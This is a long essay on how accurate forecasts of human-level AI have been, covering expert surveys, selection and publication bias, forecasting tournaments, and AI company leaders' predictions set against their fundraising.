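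The expected wait has not stayed constant either. In AI Impacts' version of the data, the median wait was thirty years, and all six predictions from before 1980 gave a shorter one. If early forecasters had been no more optimistic than later ones, the chance of this would have been one in 64. More recently, Sarma and colleagues report that the median forecast on Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, so the wait fell from about fifty years to about seven. Metaculus sets a lower bar for AGI than many other definitions do.

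Armstrong's rules may also have created some of the twenty-year predictions. If he treated "within forty years" as a range, it became a prediction of AI in twenty years.

### Do forecasters expect AI just before they die?

Kevin Kelly, an editor of Wired magazine, proposed in 2007 that people expect exciting technologies to arrive just in time for their own old age. He called this the Maes–Garreau law, after Pattie Maes of MIT and the journalist Joel Garreau. *The Maes-Garreau Point*, published on The Technium, describes a 1993 talk in which Maes compared the dates when people expected to be able to copy their minds into computers with the years when they would turn seventy. The dates matched, but she did not keep the data. Kelly later collected more predictions and found that about half fell within the forecaster's lifetime, assuming that everyone would live to 100.

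Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of these (22%) put AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death. AI Impacts found a correlation of −0.017, close to zero, between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait. If the law held, the correlation would be strongly negative, because a 30-year-old who expected to live to 80 would predict AI in fifty years and a 60-year-old with the same expectation would predict it in twenty.

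AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* treats this as evidence that wishful thinking does not strongly influence the dates people predict for AI. It also suggests the law could still hold for mind copying, which might save the forecaster's life more directly than human-level AI would.

### When experts judge well

Armstrong and Sotala expected poor forecasts before they looked at the data, based on psychologists' research into which tasks experts do well. The table below applies most of the conditions from that research to predictions of when human-level AI will arrive.

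| Experts tend to judge well when | Predicting the date of human-level AI |
|---|---|
| They get feedback, preferably at once | Someone who predicted in 2012 that AI would arrive in 2040 has to wait 28 years |
| The task is repetitive | Human-level AI can arrive for the first time only once |
| The problem is fairly predictable | The date may depend on new ideas |
| Objective analysis is available | Researchers have no agreed measure of the remaining distance |
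| They can split the problem into parts | Possible, but many forecasters rely on a general feeling |
| Others expect some errors | True, and the only clearly favorable condition |

One of their sources, Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009), concluded that the quality of an intuitive judgement depends on how predictable the environment is and how much opportunity the expert has had to learn its patterns. XCON's engineers had both advantages, but forecasters of human-level AI have had much less to learn from.

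Forecasters can improve their chances by dividing the problem into parts and making shorter-range predictions that they can check. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, also gives two reasons for optimism about forecasting. Long-run progress in fields such as genomics and solar energy has been very regular, much like Moore's law, and combining many people's forecasts usually gives a better result than picking one at random. But combining forecasts cancels only the errors that differ between people, so it does not help if most people err in the same direction.

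*Superintelligence Reading Group 2* points out that the conditions also do not show how inaccurate to expect AI dates to be. They are a good reason to be less certain of any date, but not a reason to move it earlier or later.

### Who made the predictions

AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results, repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, and entries that were not really about human-level AI. It also added some predictions the collectors had missed. This left 65 predictions, with the same median of 2030.

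Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the 65 predictions came from three groups. Five were from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from futurists who had met in the 1990s, largely through mailing lists, and 23 from people whom Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The collection therefore contains far fewer than 65 independent judgements. The collectors were also close to two of the groups. One of their employer's founders was among the futurists, and the employer had created the website that published most of Kruel's interviews. Muehlhauser thought that collectors with contacts in machine learning might have found quite different predictions.

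The original data also counted the 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists as a single prediction, with the same weight as one person's. Armstrong noticed that nobody in the data before the 1990s had predicted a wait of more than fifty years. He explained in *AI timeline predictions are we getting better* that early sceptics tended to call AI impossible, which gave him no date to record. But some people in the 1972 survey did expect to wait more than fifty years, and he left out their answers by using only the median.

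### Selection bias

AI Impacts compared predictions made since 2000 by the occupation of the person who made them. The median predicted date was 2033 for 13 AGI researchers and 2051 for 16 other AI researchers. It was about 2030 for six futurists and 2101 for six other people.

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that selection also happens within the field, because the most optimistic AI researchers are more likely to work on AGI. Suppose 100 equally well-informed students each expect human-level AI in a different year from 2031 to 2130, with a median of about 2080. If the thirty with the earliest dates become AGI researchers, their median is about 2045, and the median of the other seventy is about 2095. The AGI researchers' median is then 35 years earlier than that of the students as a whole, without any dishonesty or new information.

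The two groups in this example are 50 years apart because the students who chose other work are also 15 years more pessimistic than the whole class. A gap between groups can therefore be larger than the bias in either one, so AI Impacts treats the gap of about two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers as roughly the most that selection could explain. Selection distorts the overall record because the optimists also make predictions more often. AGI researchers made almost a third of the predictions since 2000, though they were a small part of the AI field.

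But AGI researchers may have expected AI sooner because they knew more about it, or because of the planning fallacy. In *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, Grace (2015) tried to separate these explanations by the pattern of dates each should produce. The planning fallacy might shorten every wait by the same fraction, selection would add people at the early end, and expertise might narrow the range. All three patterns roughly fitted the data, which is not surprising with so few people.

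A later forecast gives some support to the expertise explanation. In early 2026, the Metaculus median was about 2033, the same as the AGI researchers' median more than a decade earlier. This does not prove the researchers right, because human-level AI has not arrived and Metaculus uses its own definition. But treating the whole gap as bias and adding two decades to their dates would probably have made the forecast worse.

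### Publication bias

Even if every kind of expert made the same number of forecasts, those with early dates might be more likely to be published. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons. People who expect AI within ten years worry about it more than people who expect it in a century, so they write about it more, and publishers are probably more interested in their predictions. People also tend to state opinions they think others don't hold, though this favors very late dates as well as very early ones.

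A question about a particular year can have a similar effect. Suppose ten people write books about life in 2050, and each expects AI in a different decade of the century. The five who expect it before 2050 will mention it, while the others have no reason to. A researcher who collects predictions from the books will find only the early ones.

The people who collect predictions can also add to the problem. Mitchell Kapor bet Ray Kurzweil that by 2029 no computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. The original data included Kurzweil's side as a prediction of AI but left out Kapor's.

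Surveys should suffer less from these biases, because people usually answer anonymously and do not need to have something exciting to say. AI Impacts compared seven surveys or sets of interviews with public predictions by similar people. The survey medians were later in three cases, by 7, 11 and 23 years, and two years earlier in one. In the other three, they fell within the range that the public predictions suggested. AI Impacts' very rough estimate of the overall difference was less than a decade. Kruel's interviews appear on both sides of two comparisons, and the 23-year difference relies on the small group who were neither AI researchers nor futurists.

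### Self-interest and funding

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom attributed the habit of predicting human-level AI in twenty years to forecasters' self-interest. A date twenty years away is close enough to attract attention. It may also be about when the forecaster retires, which limits the damage to their reputation if they are wrong. *Two decades as the sweet spot for prognosticators of radical change* (Carrigan, 2023) reproduces the passage.

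The same passage contains a more innocent explanation. Bostrom observed that technologies that will reshape the world in less than fifteen years probably already exist as laboratory prototypes. A forecaster who honestly thinks human-level AI is feasible, but has seen no prototype, might therefore predict it in a little more than fifteen years.

If forecasters chose dates after their own retirement, younger ones should predict longer waits. The correlation between age and predicted wait is near zero, which is evidence against this and against the Maes–Garreau law. It is not evidence against a desire for attention as a motive, since people can want attention at any age.

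Armstrong and Sotala's original result seemed to weaken the self-interest explanation, because people with no AI research to fund apparently chose the same dates. But in the corrected figures, the habit is strongest among AGI researchers and futurists, who have the most to gain if others believe AI is near. Incentive bias and selection bias would each produce this pattern.

The surveys provide a rough check on whether AGI researchers deliberately exaggerated. If they named early dates in public mainly to raise money, they should name later ones in surveys, where they have less to gain. In a survey at a 2009 AGI conference, the median was 2040, seven years later than in the public predictions, and publication bias could explain that difference without any dishonesty. Deliberate exaggeration therefore probably did not move their dates by decades. But a researcher who had come to believe in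 an early date because it helped their career would give the same date in a survey, so the comparison cannot rule out that incentives biased what researchers sincerely believed.

None of these analyses compares forecasters by who paid them. Even if one found that better-funded researchers expected AI sooner, the money might not have caused their optimism. Sarma and colleagues point out that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may bring AI closer. A more useful study would track whether people's predicted dates changed after they won grants or started companies.

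## Surveys of AI researchers and how their forecasts turned out

Surveys reach people who would never have published a prediction. The earliest known survey about human-level AI dates from 1972, when most AI was hand-coded. It covered 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near AI. About 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years.

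Most of them were therefore much less optimistic than Simon or Minsky had sounded. Their median forecast was fifty years, and *Michie and overoptimism* (Grace 2015) points out that almost all later surveys gave shorter medians, usually thirty to forty years. The form seems to have offered only five choices, so some people who expected AI in 35 years may have rounded up to fifty. But 63 people answered this question, while the collection that Armstrong and Sotala studied contains only eleven other predictions from before 1980. A history based on published forecasts therefore leaves out most of the early researchers whose opinions we know. Fifty years from 1972 was 2022, so only the 42% who expected a longer wait can still be right.

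Researchers in 1972 may also have had a financial reason to play down how near AI was. That June, ten prominent men from the field and related industries met on Lake Como to discuss the dangers of machines with human-like intelligence. They included Donald Michie of Edinburgh, who published the survey. Participants said it was too early to speculate about the effects on society. *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents*, a history of the meeting, argues that this was disingenuous and partly motivated by threats to research funding. The argument is about their statements on social effects, not the dates in the survey, but it shows that concerns about funding do not always encourage bold claims.

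The results of later polls depended heavily on who answered and how they understood the question. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth summer, 41% of respondents said it would take more than fifty years for computers to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said it would never happen. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* cautions that many of them were probably students, and that some may have thought the question included consciousness. In a survey from 2012 and 2013, the median respondent gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050 (Müller and Bostrom 2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*).

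### The AI Impacts surveys

In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts began a larger series of surveys with nearly the same questions each time. She and her colleagues wrote to everyone they could reach who had recently published at leading AI conferences, and in 2023 they added more conferences and a journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the 2022 and 2023 results alongside those from 2016.

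| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Even odds that machines can do all tasks | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Even odds that machines can do all jobs | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |

The "all tasks" question defined high-level machine intelligence as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to consider feasibility, not adoption, and ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. The definition is hard to meet because it includes physical work.

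The expected date hardly changed in the six years before 2022, then moved thirteen years earlier in little more than a year. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the 2022 survey and the next one. The later survey's larger sample does not explain the change, since researchers from the added conferences gave similar answers to the rest of the respondents. But forecasts for 32 specific tasks in the same surveys moved only one year earlier on average.

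The response rate was 15%, so the people who answered might differ from those who did not. According to its *FAQ*, AI Impacts mentioned only "the future of AI progress" in the invitation as a precaution, paid respondents, and in 2023 looked up the backgrounds of many people who had not replied. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were somewhat less likely to answer and expected human-level AI sooner, so their underrepresentation made the overall forecast date slightly later. These checks cannot detect differences of opinion between people in the same group who answered and those who did not.

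Survey organizers also have funders and might want to please them. AI Impacts replies that it has easily found money for this work, and that much of the money goes to respondents, about 2,000 of whom received $50 each. This is the organization's own defense, but reusing the same questions would also make it difficult to bias the trend between surveys.

### How the wording changes the date

In the 2023 survey, the predicted date for machines doing all jobs was 69 years later than the date for all tasks, and the gap was more than sixty years in the other two surveys. This is surprising because jobs consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every job. Different people answered the two questions, and Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers differed so much. Before the question about all jobs, respondents had to predict when machines could replace truck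 drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of such a job may have made full automation seem further away. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption.

A smaller change in wording also affected the forecasts. Half of the respondents gave the year by which an event would have a stated probability, and the other half gave the probability that it would happen by a stated year. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, lists the raw answers for 2023. Respondents asked when the chance of machines doing all tasks would reach 50% gave a median of 20 years. Those asked for the chance within 20 years gave a median of 30%, and the median reached 50% only for the chance within 40 years.

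Adamczewski recommends combining the answers about tasks and jobs. He also takes the median of respondents' probabilities instead of the mean, which Grace and colleagues used, though he has very low confidence that this is an improvement. His version gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He found that people had reported the date for tasks (2047) far more widely than the date for jobs (2116). Both dates come from the same survey of thousands of experts, so a writer can truthfully cite either one, depending on how close they want AI to sound.

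A single date also doesn't show how much respondents disagreed. In Adamczewski's analysis, a quarter of them put the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%.

### Scoring the task forecasts

Nobody can score the forecasts for human-level AI yet, but the predicted dates for many of the 32 tasks in the 2016 survey have passed. Alexander graded these predictions in *Through a Glass Darkly* in 2023. The table gives some of his results, with the theorem-proving entry updated.

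| Task | Median forecast in 2016 | Median forecast in 2022 | First achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple Python code, such as a sorting program | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write a high school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
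| Prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal | 2066 | 2037 | By 2026 |

The 2016 group's forecasts looked very good in 2023. Six tasks had come sooner than the median forecasts and six later, and only Angry Birds fell outside the researchers' 90% confidence range.

The 2022 group did much worse, with nine tasks coming earlier than its median forecasts and none later. This comparison is partly unfair, because every median in 2022 was for 2024 or later, so no task could have been late by 2023. The researchers' stated probabilities are a better test. They had given eight of the nine tasks less than a 10% chance of happening as soon as they did. If their probabilities had been right, at most about three of the 32 tasks should have come that early. But the eight early tasks were not independent, since ChatGPT alone accounted for five of the tasks.

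Some of the errors in the 2022 survey were forecasts of things AI had already done. Researchers expected AI to take until 2025 to write simple Python code, but it had done so in 2021. They may have assumed that the survey would not ask about something AI could already do. Alexander therefore looked at the five tasks that ChatGPT achieved a few months after the survey, which the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

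He suspects that people without a worked-out view give a number that sounds reasonable, such as a few years for a task that seems moderately hard. In 2016, 15 of the 32 medians were exactly ten years away, which gives this some support. If he is right, the 2016 group was lucky that progress matched its round numbers. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical forecast date moved three years later. It would not have moved if people had been naming a fixed date, and would have moved six years if they had been naming a fixed number of years away.

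The largest errors were in mathematics. By 2026 AI had proved theorems of the kind that the 2016 group expected in 2066. In another AI Impacts survey, run in December 2024 with more than 1,000 researchers, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054 (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Todd points out that in September 2026 OpenAI solved the Millennium problem on the equations of fluid flow. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, followed in November. Both came about 28 years ahead of the forecast.

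### Do specialist forecasters do better?

Most AI researchers have no particular training in forecasting, so one alternative is to ask people who do. The forecasting site Metaculus gives more weight to users with good records. Alexander cites an analysis by Vasco Grilo of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on the site, 56 of them about AI. The site's forecasts beat Laplace's rule of succession both overall and on the AI questions, but their advantage was about 30% smaller on the AI questions. Those questions may simply have been harder, so the result does not prove that Metaculus users are worse at forecasting AI.

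In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, specialists and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, exchanged arguments and then made predictions about AI and other risks. Both groups underestimated AI progress on the four questions described here, the superforecasters by more. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and the AI specialists 8.6%. Across this question and three on AI benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7% and the specialists 24.6%.

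People who registered forecasts for 2025 in a survey about AI progress have a better record as a group. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, their combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, but they underestimated how fast AI companies' revenue would grow and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. They were unusually optimistic about the long run, with a median date of 2030 for high-level machine intelligence. The respondents were self-selected and followed AI closely, but this did not make their benchmark forecasts for 2025 too high.

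### The 2026 expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, also surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry and superforecasters. The panel's record on benchmarks resembles that of the other groups. In late 2025 the institute asked for the best score that AI would reach on a set of very hard programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Todd reports that AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025, so it took a few weeks at most to pass the score that the median expert expected in five years.

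In April and May 2026, the institute asked the panel about artificial general intelligence. The milestone, as defined in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), is a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job.
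- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

Experts and superforecasters first estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists would agree that such a system existed. The median was 80% for both groups. They then estimated the year it would happen, assuming that it did. The median was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts put a quarter of the probability before 2039 and another quarter after 2065.

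The 2050 date therefore leaves out the 20% chance that the panel does not agree this century. If we treat the median answers as one person's view, the overall chance of reaching the milestone by 2050 is 80% of 50%, or 40%, and it would not reach 50% until the late 2050s.

The panel's milestone is easier than the one in the AI Impacts surveys, since it excludes physical work and allows the machine to cost more than a person. But the experts' median date was three years later than the one AI researchers gave in 2023 for all tasks, despite three more years of rapid progress. The later date is only weak evidence that experts have become more cautious, because the panel consists of different people and its milestone requires a product to be on the market, not just feasible. Smaller changes in wording have had large effects on forecasts.

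### Criticism of the panel's questions

An earlier question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked the panel what percentage of panelists would choose each description as the best match. The average answer for "rapid" was 23%. The institute at first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal shows why the two differ. Suppose one forecaster is certain that 23% of panelists will choose "rapid", while another sees a 23% chance that all of them will and a 77% chance that none will. Both would answer 23%, but the first is certain that most panelists will not choose "rapid".

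The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. By then, Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* had contrasted the result with company leaders' claims. The mistake may not have changed the experts' general message, but it shows how a forecast of a panel's future opinions can be mistaken for a forecast about AI.

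A separate objection, made in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), is that even the survey's "slow" description assumed a great deal of progress. A panelist who expected less therefore had no suitable option and may have taken the descriptions as a hint about what was realistic.

Neither criticism applies directly to the 2026 date question. Panelists estimated the probability that more than half of the panel would agree, which is a real probability, and they were not given a list of scenarios. But they still had to predict a future vote. A panelist who expected AI to meet the definition in 2040 but thought colleagues would argue about it until 2045 would have to answer 2045. A footnote in the institute's post also describes the milestone as beating the top human performance on most non-physical work, which is harder than beating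 the 90th percentile.

### Were the critics of AI hype wrong?

Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated AI. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, and AI experts did somewhat better. He found that those who were too optimistic were mostly heads of AI companies, and he thought they were only slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July.

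Todd argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030. The results support his side of the debate, and he chose which forecasts to score, but he also published his own misses. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving a major open mathematics problem by the end of 2027. He had also expected AI to score 32% on a difficult mathematics benchmark by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

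These results are good evidence against the charge that AI specialists as a group exaggerate what AI will soon do. People who work in AI benefit when others are enthusiastic about it. If this incentive had strongly distorted their beliefs, their short-range forecasts since 2022 should have been too early, but they were mostly too late. However, anonymous surveys cannot show whether researchers exaggerate in public.

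They also do not show that the companies' claims were justified, because a claim can be too strong for the evidence and still look moderate beside a forecast that was too cautious. Most of the forecasts that proved too slow were about test scores or revenue. Most forecasters had also expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd agrees that they were right. Someone who predicted both rapid progress on benchmarks and mass unemployment by 2026 would have been right only about the benchmarks.

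### Short-range accuracy and distant dates

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared the registered 2025 forecasts of people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with those of people who expected it later. If the more accurate forecasters had agreed on when it would arrive, we would have a reason to trust their date. But the two groups were about equally accurate. Those who expected it later scored slightly higher, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

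The two groups can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree about what those scores will lead to. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, whose median for human-level AI was around 2031, with Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is decades away. Both could expect a model to pass a programming test but disagree about whether such models will soon take over AI research, and another year of accurate benchmark forecasts would not settle that disagreement.

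Forecasters who have repeatedly expected progress to take longer than it did should probably move their dates earlier, but their past errors do not show by how much. If a panel's forecasts have consistently allowed twice as much time as progress took, halving the wait from 2026 to 2050 would give 2038. This correction works only if the remaining steps are like the ones already scored, and a forecaster who says 2050 may be expecting a different kind of obstacle later on. Sarma and colleagues point out that experts have no record on human-level AI itself, so nobody can measure how wrong they tend to be about it.

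The experts have changed their forecasts only modestly. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked the same 264 experts and superforecasters how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity counts as 8. The average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. Because the same people answered both times, a change in membership cannot explain the rise.

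Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked together on the AI 2027 scenario of very fast progress, are among the people who follow AI most closely. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows that they moved their forecast dates for AGI later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026.

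## What AI companies say about how near AI is, and what they gain

The heads of AI companies follow the technology as closely as Lifland and Kokotajlo do, and they see models that nobody outside their companies has used. They also have to win over investors, customers and recruits, who are more likely to commit if human-level AI seems near. In 2019 Jessica Taylor, who had worked at MIRI, argued that pressures like these led people across the field to predict AI too early, and she called the result a scam.

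### Taylor's argument

Taylor began with an unnamed organization that expected AGI within about twenty years but kept many of its reasons secret, because publishing them might help someone build it sooner. A colleague said this would make a very good lie, since nobody could disprove it.

She thought the need for funding encouraged researchers to predict that AI would arrive soon. Anyone who asks for a large sum has to claim that the project is worth it, and an AI project is worth more if human-level AI is possible soon. She gave Markram's brain simulation as an example. Rivalry adds to the pressure, because researchers can cite a competitor who is close to success as a reason to fund them and to keep their plans private. This happened when American researchers warned of Japan's Fifth Generation project.

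Her third concern was the treatment of critics. Dreyfus recalled that his colleagues in AI avoided being seen at lunch with him. When Gary Marcus complained that neural networks could not reason, some researchers answered that he had no solution, or that he should publish at their conferences. Taylor pointed out that a critic who must supply a solution gives people another reason to expect AI soon.

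She did not think most of the people involved were consciously lying, and she did not claim to be certain that AGI was more than twenty years away. She said she would have written a very different essay, or none, if the technical arguments for an early date had convinced her. Her argument explains how a field could come to believe in early dates without good reason, but it cannot show that the dates are wrong.

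### Objections, and what happened next

Scott Alexander objected to calling sincere but biased reasoning a lie or a scam. He thought someone could write an equally persuasive essay about pressures to predict that AI is far off, and suggested asking AI researchers what they would feel uncomfortable saying. Taylor replied that she could not honestly have written that essay.

Another commenter said that the respectable view among AI researchers was that AGI would arrive late, and that those who remembered the AI winters feared hype would cost the field its funding again. In December 2018 both Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had said that AGI was nowhere close. A third commenter observed that charities and universities gain from describing a technology as dangerous, because they sell advice about it. Nobody in the discussion had data on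 which of these pressures was strongest.

One reader compared the organization's secrecy to that of physicists who suspected that an atomic bomb was possible and had good reason to keep quiet. Another proposed that forecasters compromise by publishing their probabilities for each date and saying how much of their case depends on reasons they will not share. Outsiders could then see how much of the case they were taking on trust, though they still could not check that part.

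The twenty years end in 2039, so the claim that provoked Taylor remains open. She posts a yearly list of AI predictions under the name jessicata, and in it she scored one of her own from 2023. She had doubted that by 2025 AI would solve both a particular word puzzle and similar ones that people find easy, and she concluded that she had underestimated language models. She also found that most of the predictions about 2025 on her list had overestimated AI, and added that people who make striking short-range predictions tend to be optimists.

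Matthews, a journalist who had shared her suspicion, changed his mind more completely. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, he recalls attending a 2015 conference and concluding that a small group had let a speculative technology distract it from helping the poor. He now thinks he was plainly wrong. One of his examples is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who projected in 2024 that AI infrastructure would attract $520 billion of investment in 2026. Matthews says the actual figure is on course to reach $650–700 billion. Aschenbrenner has a financial stake in the AI boom, having since started a fund that invests in AI, but his projection was still too low.

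Matthews has an interest too, because he works for the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, which funds people from that community. He also picked people whose bets had paid off. But anyone can check the investment figures he reports.

### Forecasts by the heads of four companies

The table covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Taylor's list supplies most of the wording from 2024 onward.

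| Date | Speaker | Forecast | Money at stake | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | AI could conceivably exceed experts in most fields within ten years | Microsoft had reportedly agreed to invest $10 billion | Open until 2033 |
| May 2023 | Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Human-level AI could be a few years away, perhaps within a decade | Google pays for the laboratory | Open until 2033 |
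| July 2023 | Elon Musk, xAI | Superintelligence in five or six years | He was launching xAI | Open until 2029 |
| August 2023 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | In two or three years, AI could pass for a well-educated person in an hour's conversation | Amazon announced an investment of up to $4 billion the next month | Roughly right |
| 2024 | Musk | AI "will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | xAI raised $6 billion in May | Wrong |
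| January 2025 | Altman | AGI "will probably get developed during this president's term" | OpenAI announced a $40 billion funding round in March | Open until January 2029 |
| January 2025 | Amodei | AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks", quite likely in two or three years | Anthropic raised $3.5 billion in March | Open until January 2028 |
| March 2025 | Amodei | AI writes 90% of code in three to six months | As above | Wrong by the deadline, in Taylor's judgement |
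| March 2025 | Anthropic | AI that matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027 | As above | Open |
| 2025 | Hassabis | AI that can invent its own scientific hypotheses, as Einstein did, "probably like 3-5 years away" | Google pays for the laboratory | Open until 2030 |
| 2025 | Musk | Superintelligence in 2025 or "next year for sure" | xAI raised $10 billion in debt and shares that summer | Almost certainly wrong |
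| October 2025 | Altman | An AI research "intern" by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by 2028 | OpenAI had just restructured to raise capital more easily | OpenAI says it met the first goal |
| Late 2025 | OpenAI | AI capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026, more significant ones from 2028 | As above | The first part was far too cautious |

Nearly every forecast came within months of a funding deal, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI raised money so often that a forecast on almost any date would have fallen close to one. The timing is therefore weak evidence that fundraising influenced the forecasts. The evidence would be stronger if their leaders predicted later dates for AI when they were not raising money, but such periods have been rare.

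The comparison with Hassabis is a little more informative. He does not depend on outside investors, and of the forecasts made in 2025, his predicts the latest date. That fits incentive bias, but there are only four speakers, and his test, inventing something like relativity, is harder than the others'. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, avoids the term AGI because experts use it so differently, an objection that applies to most of the rows.

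Hassabis also said in 2018 that AGI was nowhere close, when he already ran the same laboratory for the same owner. His incentives had grown by 2025, as had company spending on AI, but someone who said whatever suited his employer would have had reason to name an early date in 2018 too. By 2011, when DeepMind was a tiny startup, his co-founder Shane Legg was already predicting human-level AI for about 2028, and in 2025 Legg pointed out that this date was three years away. The boom of the 2020s cannot have caused a forecast that old. More likely, expecting AGI in 2028 made Legg unusually willing to start a company to build it, which is selection bias.

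The forecasts that have clearly failed are the short-term, sweeping ones, especially Musk's. Amodei's prediction about code is harder to judge. Taylor called it false "in the relevant sense" because she did not consider lines of code a sensible measure, but some of her readers thought he had meant lines. OpenAI was too cautious in forecasting very small discoveries for 2026, since its models solved the Millennium problem on fluid flow that September. The company therefore does not always exaggerate.

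### OpenAI's "research intern"

Altman's forecast of an AI intern is the only one in the table that a company has formally declared fulfilled. He made the forecast in a livestream in October 2025. TechCrunch's article *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028* reports that OpenAI completed its change into a public benefit corporation on the same day, which gave it new ways to raise capital.

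On 6 September 2026 the company reported success. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an intern is a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The supporting figures were mostly about use:

- By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person in the research organization worked.
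- The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices customers pay.
- Researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since January 2025, although they also had more computing power.
- More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports the first of these figures as three days of "research output" for each human day. But OpenAI had counted how long the agents ran, so even an agent that spends eight hours on a failed experiment adds a full day to the total.

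Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the result, which is a serious weakness. An AI program classified the tasks as successes or failures, and OpenAI left out those with uncertain outcomes. The definition also mentions tasks of a few days, but the intervention figure stops at eight hours.

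The claim is still easier to believe than most of those in the table, because it is modest and OpenAI published facts that weaken it. The company acknowledged the interventions, said that high-level planning was a minimal part of what agents did, and warned that research as a whole would probably not speed up as much as these measures. On the same day, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory could responsibly keep expanding at full speed for much longer, and called for mandatory safety rules. Kahn notes a tension here, since Pachocki also thought the best argument for training smarter models quickly was the need to build defenses.

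### How far an interested claim should move us

A claim can be true even if the speaker gains from making it, so ignoring it wastes information. How strongly it counts as evidence depends on how much more likely the speaker is to make it if it is true than if it is false.

Suppose a reader thinks human-level AI has a 20% chance of arriving by 2030, and a company head then says that it will. The reader thinks someone in this job would say so 95% of the time if it were true and 80% of the time if it were false. In 1,000 such cases, AI would arrive by 2030 in 200, and the company head would have predicted it in 190 of those. It would not arrive by then in the other 800, and the company head would have predicted it in 640 of those. So 190 of the 830 predictions would be correct, and the reader's probability should rise from 20% to about 23%.

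Now suppose another speaker would make the claim 70% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false. There would be 140 correct claims and 80 incorrect ones, so the probability should rise to about 64%. This speaker is less likely than the company head to announce a true early date, but this speaker's announcement is much better evidence.

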